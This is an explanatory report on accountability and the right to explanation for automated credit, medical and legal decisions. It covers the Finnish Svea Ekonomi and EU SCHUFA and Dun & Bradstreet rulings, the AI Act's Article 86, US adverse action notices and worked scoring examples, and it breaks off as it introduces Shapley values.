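# Explanation and accountability when AI systems make financial, medical and legal decisions

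## Accountability and the part explanation plays in it

Banks, insurers, hospitals, courts and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions about people, or to help their staff make them. Software can refuse a loan, flag a patient as high-risk or rate a defendant's chance of reoffending. Legislators, supervisors and judges have long controlled decisions like these partly by making decision-makers give reasons, and many now ask the same of organisations that use AI. How much this achieves depends on who asks for the reasons, what counts as a reason, whether the reasons given are true, and what happens if they are bad.

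Most of these systems contain a model, a mathematical procedure that turns facts about a case into an output such as a score. Each fact that goes into the model, such as income or age, is called an input feature. Engineers build a trained model by running a program over past cases, such as old loans marked as repaid or defaulted, rather than by writing its rules by hand. The program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit those results well. A small model may have a dozen numbers that a clerk could read off a sheet of paper, but the largest have billions or more, and nobody can trace how the model gets from input to output by reading them. People call a model a black box when they cannot trace this, because the model is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret.

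Language models, the kind behind chatbots, are very large models trained on text. Given some text, they continue it by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. They can therefore produce both a decision and fluent reasons for it, but those reasons may not match whatever produced the decision.

### One refused loan

In July 2015 a man in his thirties from a thinly populated part of Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit. The finance company Svea Ekonomi turned him down, and he asked why. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first replied that it did not have to justify its decision. It then said that it had relied on a rating from an outside scoring service, which used statistics and did not assess individual applicants' creditworthiness. The company agreed that this might seem unfair.

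The man complained to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, whose office spent more than a year on the case. He had no payment defaults in the company's own records or in the credit register, and the company had not asked about his income. The decision therefore rested on his score, which was based on his place of residence, sex, age and mother tongue. The scoring service awarded points according to how common bad credit records were in each group of the population. Men got fewer points than women because they default more often, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

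The ombudsman failed to settle the matter and took it to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. In March 2018 the tribunal found multiple discrimination, prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of 100,000 euros. Svea Ekonomi would have to pay if it did not change its policy within six months, according to *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021), a recording from Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. The company objected that no outside body should define its credit criteria and said it would appeal, but never did.

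The man's case went through a decision, a record of it, an explanation, questioning, a judgement and a consequence, which took two years and eight months in all. The record is the easiest of these to forget, but nobody can explain a 2015 refusal in 2017 unless someone kept the inputs and the score. Finland's Financial Supervisory Authority (FIN-FSA) found in its *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers' creditworthiness* (2026) that some lenders do not keep their creditworthiness documents even for the length of the loan.

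### What accountability requires

People stretch the word "accountability" to cover openness, efficiency and good behaviour in general. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, compared it to a dustbin of good intentions and proposed a narrower definition that makes it possible to check whether accountability exists. He defined it as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

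Svea Ekonomi was the actor. It was the deployer, the organisation that used the scoring system to make decisions, while another firm had built it. The forum is less obvious. The applicant, the affected person in this case, asked for reasons, but in 2015 he could do nothing to a company that dismissed his request, so by Bovens's test their exchange was not yet accountability. It became accountability once the ombudsman could investigate and a tribunal could fine the company. Bovens allows for this division of labour, since many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone and other bodies act on their findings. That is one reason he writes of "consequences" and avoids the more legal term "sanctions". He also holds that consequences need only be possible, whether or not anyone imposes them. A conditional fine fits that description fairly well, since a company that complies owes nothing.

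If the company had answered candidly in 2015 that the man had too few points because he was male, young, rural and Finnish-speaking, but none of the later steps had followed, he would have had a true explanation and no loan. So would the next applicant like him. The philosopher Vredenburgh (2022), who makes one of the fullest cases for giving people reasons in *The Right to Explanation*, concedes that an explanation of why the state refused someone benefits cannot overturn the refusal if there is no appeals process. She adds that an appeals process does little for people who cannot tell whether they should appeal.

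Holding a company accountable for one fault also does not correct its others. The tribunal's ruling dealt with what went into the lender's score. A year later, in April 2019, Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman announced decisions about the same lender, one of them on a different customer's complaint. *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019) reports that the company's notices still did not describe the logic of its automated decisions well enough for an applicant to understand the grounds. The ombudsman ordered the company to change the notices and to tell the complainant how the automated decision worked.

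### Explanation, transparency and justification

People often use these three words as if they were interchangeable, and the refused loan is a good place to pull them apart.

An explanation is an account, understandable to a person, of how particular inputs led to a particular decision. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) uses nearly the same definition. For this loan, the explanation is that the applicant had no credit history to score, so his points came from his sex, age, language and address, and a woman or a Swedish speaker would have passed.

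Transparency is access to the inner workings of a system. Here it would have meant handing over the scoring service's table of points and the population figures behind it. A patient applicant could have worked out the explanation on his own from a table that simple, but not from a model of several billion numbers, even with complete access to it. Bovens also distinguishes transparency from accountability because an organisation can publish everything without any particular body examining it.

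A justification is an argument that a decision was right or permitted, whatever process produced it. Equinet reports that the lender offered economic reasons as its justification. The Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, granted that statistical methods are often quick and inexpensive but insisted that lenders must not use them to discriminate. The economic argument would apply equally well to any cheap method of refusing people, so it does not explain why this man was refused.

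If justifications are accepted in place of explanations, a deployer with good lawyers can defend a decision whose causes it does not know. The philosopher Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, calls this kind of argument a "mere justification" and points out that people may need explanations most when a decision was unjustified. An unjustified decision still has a cause, and someone has to find that cause to prevent the same mistake from happening again.

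### What explanations are for

The most practical use of explanation is finding errors. An Australian government system that looked for welfare overpayments divided each person's yearly income evenly across fortnights. Seasonal workers therefore appeared to have earned money in fortnights when they had earned little or nothing, and received debt notices by mistake. Vredenburgh observes that once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct their notices without a detailed account of how the system had handled their own case.

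Explanations also show when a decision rests on forbidden grounds, as in the Finnish case, and they let people contest a decision. Contesting a decision requires more than a list of the data used. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, notes that a person may accept every fact behind a decision and still reject the reasoning. The Finnish applicant's data were accurate, since he was a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties who lived in the countryside. A right to inspect and correct them would not have helped him.

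An explanation can also guide what someone does next. An applicant who learns that her debts are too high can pay some of them down and try again. The explanation of the Finnish refusal was useless for this purpose, because the man could not change his age or his mother tongue, but it was decisive for exposing discrimination. How good an explanation is therefore depends on what someone wants it for.

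Finally, giving reasons is a way of showing respect. Buijsman reviews the view, from work on procedural justice, that people should have a hearing even when the right result could be reached without one. This purpose is real but the easiest to fake, because a polite but false explanation can leave a person feeling well treated. Lazar requires an explanation to give its audience a justified understanding of the decision, not just a feeling of understanding.

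An explanation that gives one audience a justified understanding may be useless to another, because audiences differ in their goals and abilities. Four audiences matter most for decisions in finance, medicine and law. The affected person wants to know whether to object and what to change, and usually has no training in statistics. A supervisor, such as a banking authority, cares less about one refusal than about whether a model is sound across many thousands of loans, and it can obtain documents and hire specialists to read them. A professional user, such as a doctor or a loan officer, must decide whether to rely on the output, often within minutes. A court needs reasons that it can test against the law and the evidence and that the opposing side can challenge.

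### Do people have a right to reasons?

Vredenburgh holds that a right limits what decision-makers may do and must meet three conditions. It must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, the protection must be necessary for that interest, and the burden must be one people can reasonably bear. Her argument concerns the interest in "informed self-advocacy", which includes being able to put one's interests to those who make the rules, plan one's life around the rules, and hold decision-makers to account when they misapply them. This interest becomes weighty in institutions that rank some people over others and can't realistically be avoided. Credit is a fair example in a society where a decent life depends on borrowing.

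Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that evidence of unfairness cannot take the place of an explanation. Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. Each application included a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants do not have a lawyer in the family, and without knowing why an employer thinks a test result matters, they cannot tell whether they have anything to complain about.

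The burden of producing and using explanations is the hard part of Vredenburgh's argument. A simple explanation may be too crude to use, while a detailed one is expensive to produce and hard to read. She settles for high-level rules that state what the decision-maker counts, why it counts it, and what generally leads people to succeed or fail. She also proposes free experts to help people use this information. The Finnish case supports both proposals. The scoring service's rule could be stated in one sentence, and stating it would have forced the lender to argue that a rural address bears on repayment, which the tribunal denied. The applicant also had free expert help from the ombudsman's office.

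Lazar argues for a duty to explain on different grounds, and thinks decision-makers owe it mainly to the political community and only secondarily to the person refused. AI systems give some people more power over others. Except in emergencies, power is permissible only if its holders have a right to it and follow proper procedures. Citizens must be able to check both conditions, so the powerful must be able to explain how they decide. To show how secrecy undermines authority, Lazar imagines a town that appoints a thousand litter wardens through a secret computer draw and keeps no record. A resident ordered to pick up rubbish cannot tell a real warden from an impostor, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its wardens any authority.

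On this view, it is enough that a reasonably competent citizen could establish how the system as a whole works, sometimes through representatives who see the details in private. People do not need a letter explaining each decision. Lazar also accepts black boxes under some conditions. A patient may sensibly prefer an unexplained treatment that works better, because trials can measure the results, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. Lending to strangers meets these conditions poorly. The lender's interests differ from the applicant's, and a person who never receives a loan cannot show that he would have repaid it. But Lazar's argument is weaker for private firms than for the state. A company that merely operates with the public's permission must show that it has that permission, and Lazar allows that his procedural standards may not apply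 to it. For a lender like Svea Ekonomi, Vredenburgh's argument matters more.

Not everyone accepts that there is such a right. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that each of its most popular versions is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way to achieve the same good than some other measure. They accept that occasionally only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. Cordasco and Véliz, in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, argue that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right, because requiring reasons that are both true and checkable makes decisions worse when decision-makers have to discover their criteria as they go. They leave room for duties to explain that rest on legality, fairness or trust, and such duties would still support the Finnish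 applicant's complaint, which was about unlawful discrimination.

The refused loan partly supports Karlan and Kugelberg, because a statistician with the lender's approval rates by sex and language could have found the discrimination without explaining a single decision. But nobody had done so, and the case began because one customer asked a question and would not accept the reply. Pimiä called the ruling the first legal decision on discrimination in automated lending, but added that the procedure was not exceptional and that, as far as her office knew, other creditors used similar scoring. That makes the fault hard to describe as rare and scattered. In its 2026 review, eight years after the ruling, FIN-FSA found lenders that had never checked the criteria in their scoring models against equality law. Under amendments due to take effect in Finland in November 2026, a lender that rejects an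 application must generally give its grounds in writing if the customer asks.

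## When an explanation is owed and what it must contain

Giving reasons takes time, so no society asks for them after every decision. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, looked at when people already expect reasons from each other to work out when to expect them from AI systems. They point out that a doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. Newly qualified doctors therefore have to explain their decisions to senior ones, while experienced doctors do not, because they make fewer mistakes and their time is worth more.

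The group concluded that people feel entitled to reasons for a decision when three conditions hold. The decision must affect someone besides the person who made it. Knowing whether it was a mistake must have some value, usually because somebody could then be compensated or decide better next time. And there must be some grounds to suspect a mistake. Investors owe nobody an account of their strategy when they lose their own money, but may owe a client one when they lose the client's. A casino that loses to a roulette player has no use for the player's reasons, because it cannot get the money back and the same situation will not come up again.

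A decision can arouse suspicion because of the information behind it, its outcome, or who made it. For example, a surgeon might postpone an operation because of the phase of the moon, which is irrelevant, or a lender might fail to check an applicant's credit report, which is relevant. An outcome is suspicious when two identical applicants get different answers, or when a self-driving car swerves off an empty road. Company directors may have to explain even decisions that look proper, because they could enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense. People need less evidence of a mistake before they demand reasons if the injury is serious, and they demand reasons even for a minor harm if the evidence is strong.

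The Finnish applicant who could not buy building materials on credit met all of these conditions partly by luck. He had no record of unpaid debts, so the refusal looked strange. If he had once missed a phone bill, he would probably have blamed that and never suspected his sex or his mother tongue. Suspicion is therefore a poor way to decide which automated decisions need explaining, because people are often told only that they were refused. Kyle Behm, the rejected job applicant in Vredenburgh's example, had the same difficulty.

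### How American law asks people for reasons

The three conditions fit the outline of an American lawsuit fairly well. A claimant must show an injury the court can remedy, then produce some evidence of wrongdoing before the defendant has to answer. Beyond that outline, Doshi-Velez and colleagues found that legal requirements to give reasons vary widely.

A judge must explain a criminal sentence so that the defendant can detect and challenge an error, but can rule on a request for a hearing with little or no explanation. A jury never has to explain why it believed a witness, even though its verdict may matter more than anything the judge does. One defence of this rule is that jurors who had to answer to the public might prefer popular verdicts to legally correct ones. Another is that challenges to jurors' reasoning would weaken confidence in trials and overload the courts.

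Government agencies must publicly explain a new policy when they adopt it. When an agency later applies the policy to one person, a court will usually presume the agency was right, and the agency only has to show that its decision was not arbitrary. Some national security decisions need no explanation.

Under strict liability, the defendant's reasons don't matter. Someone injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without finding out how the manufacturer chose the design, because the manufacturer was better placed to test it than the customer. Divorce no longer requires an explanation either. Before 1969, a spouse had to prove abuse, adultery, desertion or some other wrong. California dropped the requirement that year, and every other state has since done the same.

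People who allege discrimination usually have to present some evidence of intentional bias before the other side must respond. But the 2017 survey found that in jury selection, employment and housing, statistics could be enough if they showed that a process disproportionately excluded one race or sex. This exception is important for AI because one model may decide thousands of cases in the same way, which provides plenty of data for such statistics.

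The survey suggests that the law does not consistently demand more reasons when more depends on a decision. A jury, for example, can send someone to prison for life without giving any. Doshi-Velez and colleagues attribute the variation to social norms, the costs and benefits of explaining, the decision-maker's exposure to outside pressure and "a degree of historical accident". Legislators writing rules for AI therefore have no single standard for people that they can copy.

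### What the answer should contain

There is much more agreement about what counts as an answer. When people question a decision, they generally want to know how much some particular fact influenced it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
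- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

A list of the main factors, ideally in order of importance, lets an outsider check that a family court considered the child's interests or that a prosecutor ignored race. It helps less with information that has both proper and improper uses. A lender needs an applicant's address to send letters, so having it on file is little evidence of misuse. Stronger evidence would be that the same applicant would have received the loan with a different address. Comparing similar cases tests consistency. A bank may treat income as decisive, but customers would have reason to object if it did so for one applicant and hardly considered income for the next.

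With software, it is often easy to test whether changing one factor would change a decision. Someone reruns the model with that input altered and compares the results, without having to publish the model or understand how it works internally. But this test can miss indirect effects. A model that never receives a customer's sex as an input may still use shopping habits as a proxy for it. A company therefore needs to know its customers' sex to show that its model does not use it, even indirectly.

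### The European rule on automated decisions

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, people can ask about an automated decision without alleging that anything went wrong. The GDPR instead limits these requests according to how the organisation reached the decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

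This apparent ban has large exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary to enter into or carry out a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

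That list of safeguards does not include explanation, which is mentioned only in recital 71 of the preamble. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no rights by themselves. Article 15(1)(h), which is binding, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision and about its significance and expected consequences. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or the reasons a particular person was refused. Doshi-Velez and colleagues, writing before the GDPR took effect, thought the regulation required explanation only in very limited contexts.

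The word "solely" caused a separate problem. In consumer lending, one company often calculates the score and another refuses the loan. The lender can say that an employee made the decision, and the scoring company can say that it didn't make one. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, addressed this in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a large German credit-scoring company. After a lender refused an applicant, SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation from either company, because the lender did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA would not have had to tell her.

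The SCHUFA ruling puts the duty to explain on the company that is able to explain. By the same reasoning, the service that scored the Finnish applicant would probably have owed him an explanation, since the lender relied on its rating and never asked about his income. It is less clear how the ruling applies when a lender's staff regularly approve people with low scores. Someone then has to find out how heavily the lender relied on the score, which the applicant would have difficulty doing.

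### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, identified in court papers as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. Her case led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the leading ruling on what the GDPR entitles people like her to know.

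Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain to CK the logic of its assessment. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had. It had given her a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but when CK applied to the City Council of Vienna to enforce it, the council refused because it considered that the company had done its duty, although the company had given her nothing new since the ruling.

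CK challenged the council before the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to hand over. The expert listed four items as a minimum:

- the personal data about CK that went into the factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company gave her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

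A hypothetical scorecard shows what each item contributes. Suppose a company gives applicants 10 points if they are aged 18 to 25 and 20 points if they are aged 26 to 40. It gives 10 points for an address in one district, 30 for an address in another, and 20 for three years at the same address. An applicant needs 50 points in total to pass. A woman of 25 who has lived for three years in the lower-scoring district gets 10 + 10 + 20 = 40 and fails. If she knows only that the factors have equal weighting, she cannot tell which of them made her fail. If she has all four items, she can see that she would have passed at 26.

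The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the explanation against other cases. There was good reason to check, because the company had apparently explained one calculation while the operator relied on another. According to the information the company had given CK, her credit was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal had found her not creditworthy enough for a bill of 10 euros a month. The Vienna court therefore asked the Court of Justice whether people are entitled to enough information to verify what a company tells them. The judges argued that the right would otherwise be useless, because any company could give false information.

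In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) contains "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers how the automated mechanism worked and the result it reached for the person. The Court derived this from the right to contest a decision, which people cannot exercise effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. The ruling settled the old dispute over the wording, and the right to an explanation no longer depended on the preamble alone.

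A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The explanation must be concise and plain, and the company cannot use the complexity of the calculation as an excuse. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not follow either. For credit profiles, the judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. On the invented scorecard, the company would tell the applicant that she would have passed if she had been 26 or had lived in the other district.

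Such a statement answers the question Doshi-Velez and colleagues posed eight years earlier about changing a factor, and people can understand it without mathematics. But it may leave the company free to choose which changes to mention. If the company told the applicant about her address and left out her age, the statement would be true but would omit the factor most likely to matter in a discrimination claim. The judges said only that the Vienna court could find such a statement sufficient, so a national court that sees this problem can still ask for more.

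The Court of Justice was firmer about the company's duty to tell CK the truth than about her means of checking it. She could demand the profile that the company had produced for the phone operator if she had never received it. The company also had to explain how it had reached the result in that profile and why that result differed from the one it had reported to her. But the court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum or give CK a direct right to see how other people had scored.

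A company that believes the information it owes contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access wherever it would compromise a business secret. The judges ruled this out because EU law requires the authority or court to weigh the competing interests in each case, so a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance.

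This division of labour makes sense because a court's expert can test a formula that would mean nothing to most applicants, while the applicant gets a plain explanation. But the procedure covers only information that the company owes the applicant, and a company may argue that it never owed her the formula. A supervisory authority can avoid that argument because Article 58 of the GDPR lets it obtain all the information it needs for its work.

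Very few people with a dispute over a phone contract would spend as long as CK did enforcing their right to an explanation. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the EU Court of Justice's judgment, and the Vienna court then still had to apply that judgment.

### When a person takes part in the decision

The GDPR rule is a poor fit when a loan officer reads a score, looks through the file and then refuses the loan, because a decision the officer really weighed was not solely automated. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a separate right that applies here. In the current wording, given in *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the right covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, so human involvement does not remove it. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects,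 and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer then owes "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. In the loan officer's case, the bank would have to tell the applicant how the score contributed to the refusal and what else led to it. The explanation must cover more than the model, since the officer's own reasons may be among the main elements. The applicant can also demand it from the bank, which dealt with her, whereas under the GDPR after SCHUFA she may have to seek an explanation from a scoring company she has never heard of.

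Article 86 applies only to uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* says these include credit checks, pricing for life and health insurance, eligibility for public benefits, and justice. Leaseurope, the trade body for the leasing industry, notes that the credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so a bank that blocks a customer on suspicion of fraud may owe no explanation under this article. Annex III also lists safety components in roads, utilities and other critical infrastructure, but the right to an explanation does not cover them. Most diagnostic software is high-risk because it is part of a regulated medical device, which puts it under Annex I, and Article 86 does not cover Annex I.

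A system can also be exempt from the high-risk class if, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*). The provider, the company that supplies the system, judges for itself whether the exemption applies. The Act does not exempt systems that profile people, so ordinary credit scoring should remain high-risk. A tool that sorts documents for a benefits officer might be exempt, and the claimant would then have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of what the tool did.

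Under its last paragraph, Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. An essay from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, argues that the article may therefore have limited practical effect, since it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. The more broadly courts read the GDPR, as they did in SCHUFA, the fewer cases Article 86 covers. A loan applicant may also need to know how much the loan officer relied on the score, which is one of the things she wants explained, before she can tell which law applies and whom to ask.

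The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for Article 86 and wants guidelines to strengthen it. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) recommends that deployers explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and that they give reasons within a short deadline if they think they owe no explanation. BEUC also wants explanations detailed enough to reveal breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, so that people can complain to the authorities under Article 85. It argues that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling supports this, because the judges based their reading of the GDPR's requirements on what people need the information for. The argument is reasonable, but Article 86 requires an explanation only of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A court would have to read it generously to find a duty to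 disclose flaws in the training data.

### Whether Article 86 applies yet

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so legislators postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 by moving the start of Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in Chapter IX, whose start date they did not move. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the omnibus does not change the date of obligations it does not specifically address. The right to an explanation has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026.

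A bank could argue that Article 86 does not yet apply to credit scoring. The article covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), the provision that makes Annex III systems high-risk, is postponed until December 2027. A customer could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

The bank's other objection is harder to answer. Under the amended Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the high-risk rules start, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The Act counts deployers as operators, and every scoring system that a bank uses in December 2026 is already in service. On a literal reading, the bank's customers therefore have no claim under Article 86 today, and will have none after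 December 2027 unless the system's design changes significantly. The customer's best reply is that the omnibus's preamble discusses this grace period in terms of providers and their products, not the people deployers make decisions about.

Even if the customer wins that argument, the postponement makes the right much harder to use. The postponed part of the Act includes the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, and the provider's duty to give deployers the information they need to interpret the output. Until December 2027, an applicant may therefore have to ask for an explanation without having been told that a system was involved, and the bank may have to give one without the information it needs from the provider.

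The AI omnibus left the GDPR's rules in place, but the Commission proposed a second omnibus in November 2025 that would change them. It would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into something closer to a conditional permission. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised this change, and its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop it. In August 2026 Kowalski reported that the proposal was still before the European Parliament, with further negotiations likely. usd, a German consultancy, expects agreement in the first half of 2027 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*). Article 22 and the rulings based on it therefore still stand for now.

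### Britain, California and Colorado

Britain has already relaxed its rules on significant automated decisions, which it used to generally prohibit. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, and the new rules have been in force since February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The rules apply when there is no "meaningful human involvement", so they still cover a lender whose employee approves every refusal without reviewing it. People can still request meaningful information about the logic behind a decision. British courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet ruling into account, but it does not bind them because it came after Brexit.

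The United States has no general federal right to an explanation, although federal law makes lenders state their reasons for refusing credit. California has gone furthest towards a general rule for automated decisions. Its privacy regulator's rules apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. These businesses must notify people beforehand and, on request, explain the system's logic and how it led to the outcome in their case. But the state's privacy law exempts much of the data covered by federal financial and medical privacy laws, so a good deal of bank lending and hospital care falls outside the rules.

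Colorado's 2024 AI law set stricter requirements. When a high-risk system contributed to an adverse decision, the deployer had to state the principal reasons without waiting for a request, and disclose how and to what extent the system had contributed, what kinds of data it had used, and where the data came from. The person affected could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. This covers much of what BEUC wants from Article 86, and it would have spared the Finnish applicant his first round of letters. But the state legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026 before anyone had to comply, and pressure to rewrite it continued into 2026. The 2024 text therefore shows what a legislature can require, but it may not reflect what deployers in Colorado owe today.

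## Turning a credit score into reasons for refusal

Colorado has since amended its law. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks there will have to tell customers when they use AI in decisions that affect them, show them all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes. But a customer who receives a long list of data about herself still has to guess which items led to the refusal. Federal law has addressed this problem for about half a century by requiring lenders to tell applicants why they refused them.

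The U.S. Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating, requires a lender that takes "adverse action" against an applicant to give her a statement of reasons. Adverse action includes refusing credit, closing an individual customer's account, or worsening its terms. The letter telling her of the action is called an adverse action notice. Section 1002.9 of Regulation B contains the detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes the regulation with an official commentary.

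### What the notice must contain

A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses her, the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* lets it either give its reasons then or tell her that she can have them if she asks within 60 days. The reasons must be "specific" and include the principal ones. The lender may not reply that she fell short of its internal standards or that her score was too low. The Finnish lender that told its customer it had relied on an outside rating would probably not have met this requirement.

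The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, says the notice must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. It can't leave out a principal reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to repayment. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The regulation doesn't fix the number of reasons, though the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

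If the applicant passes the scoring stage but a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the officer looked at facts that the model had already scored. If her score falls in a grey area and an officer then refuses her, the notice must give reasons from both the score and the officer's review.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose it, along with up to four key factors that lowered it (five if one of them is the number of recent credit enquiries). The CFPB warns that listing these factors does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal. The factors explain the score, but the lender may have refused the applicant for another reason, such as her income.

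An American notice can therefore be very short and omit the what-if comparisons that the European judges suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

### Choosing the reasons

Suppose a lender scores applicants on their annual income in thousands of dollars, the number of payments they have recently missed, and their years at their current address:

score = 0.04 × income − 0.5 × missed payments + 0.1 × years at address

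The lender approves anyone who scores at least 1.0. A woman who earns 30,000 dollars, has missed two payments and moved in a year ago scores 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the lender refuses her. The formula is easy to follow, but it doesn't determine the main reason for the refusal. Her income raised her score more than anything else did. It becomes a reason for refusal only if the lender compares it with a higher income, which the lender has to choose.

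The commentary allows the lender to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among all applicants, or among those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The reasons for refusal are the factors on which she falls furthest below the average.

Suppose applicants earn an average of 40,000 dollars, have missed an average of 0.5 payments and have spent an average of six years at the same address, which gives a score of 1.95. Suppose also that those who only just pass tend to be better paid but have poor payment records and moved recently, averaging 45,000 dollars, 1.6 missed payments and one year at the same address, which gives a score of 1.1. The table shows how many points the refused woman loses compared with each group, and compared with an imaginary applicant who has the best value on every input.

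| Comparison | Income | Missed payments | Years at address | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (40, 0.5, 6) | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.50 | Missed payments |
| Applicants who only just passed (45, 1.6, 1) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | Income |
| Best values (80, 0, 10) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | Income |

The lender could give missed payments or income as the main reason for the same refusal, and the commentary would support either one.

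The commentary does not list the comparison with the best values. A lender may use another method only if the results are substantially similar to those of an accepted one, and this method would have trouble meeting that test. Suppose a second applicant earns 45,000 dollars but otherwise matches the first. She scores 0.9 and is also refused. Compared with the best values, she loses 1.4 points on income and 1.0 on missed payments, so her notice would list income first, although she earns more than the average applicant. Under either accepted comparison, her notice would not mention income at all.

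When a credit model has a thousand inputs, the choice of comparison determines which four the notice gives the applicant as reasons. The choice matters much less when the model has only three inputs, because the notice can list them all.

### Shapley values

The commentary's comparisons suit a scorecard, where each factor earns its own points. In many newer models, the effect of one input depends on the others, so there are no separate points to compare. Lenders can then use feature attribution, which is any method that gives each input a share of the credit or blame for the output. The result is a post hoc explanation, which a separate procedure generates after the decision instead of reading it directly from the decision process.

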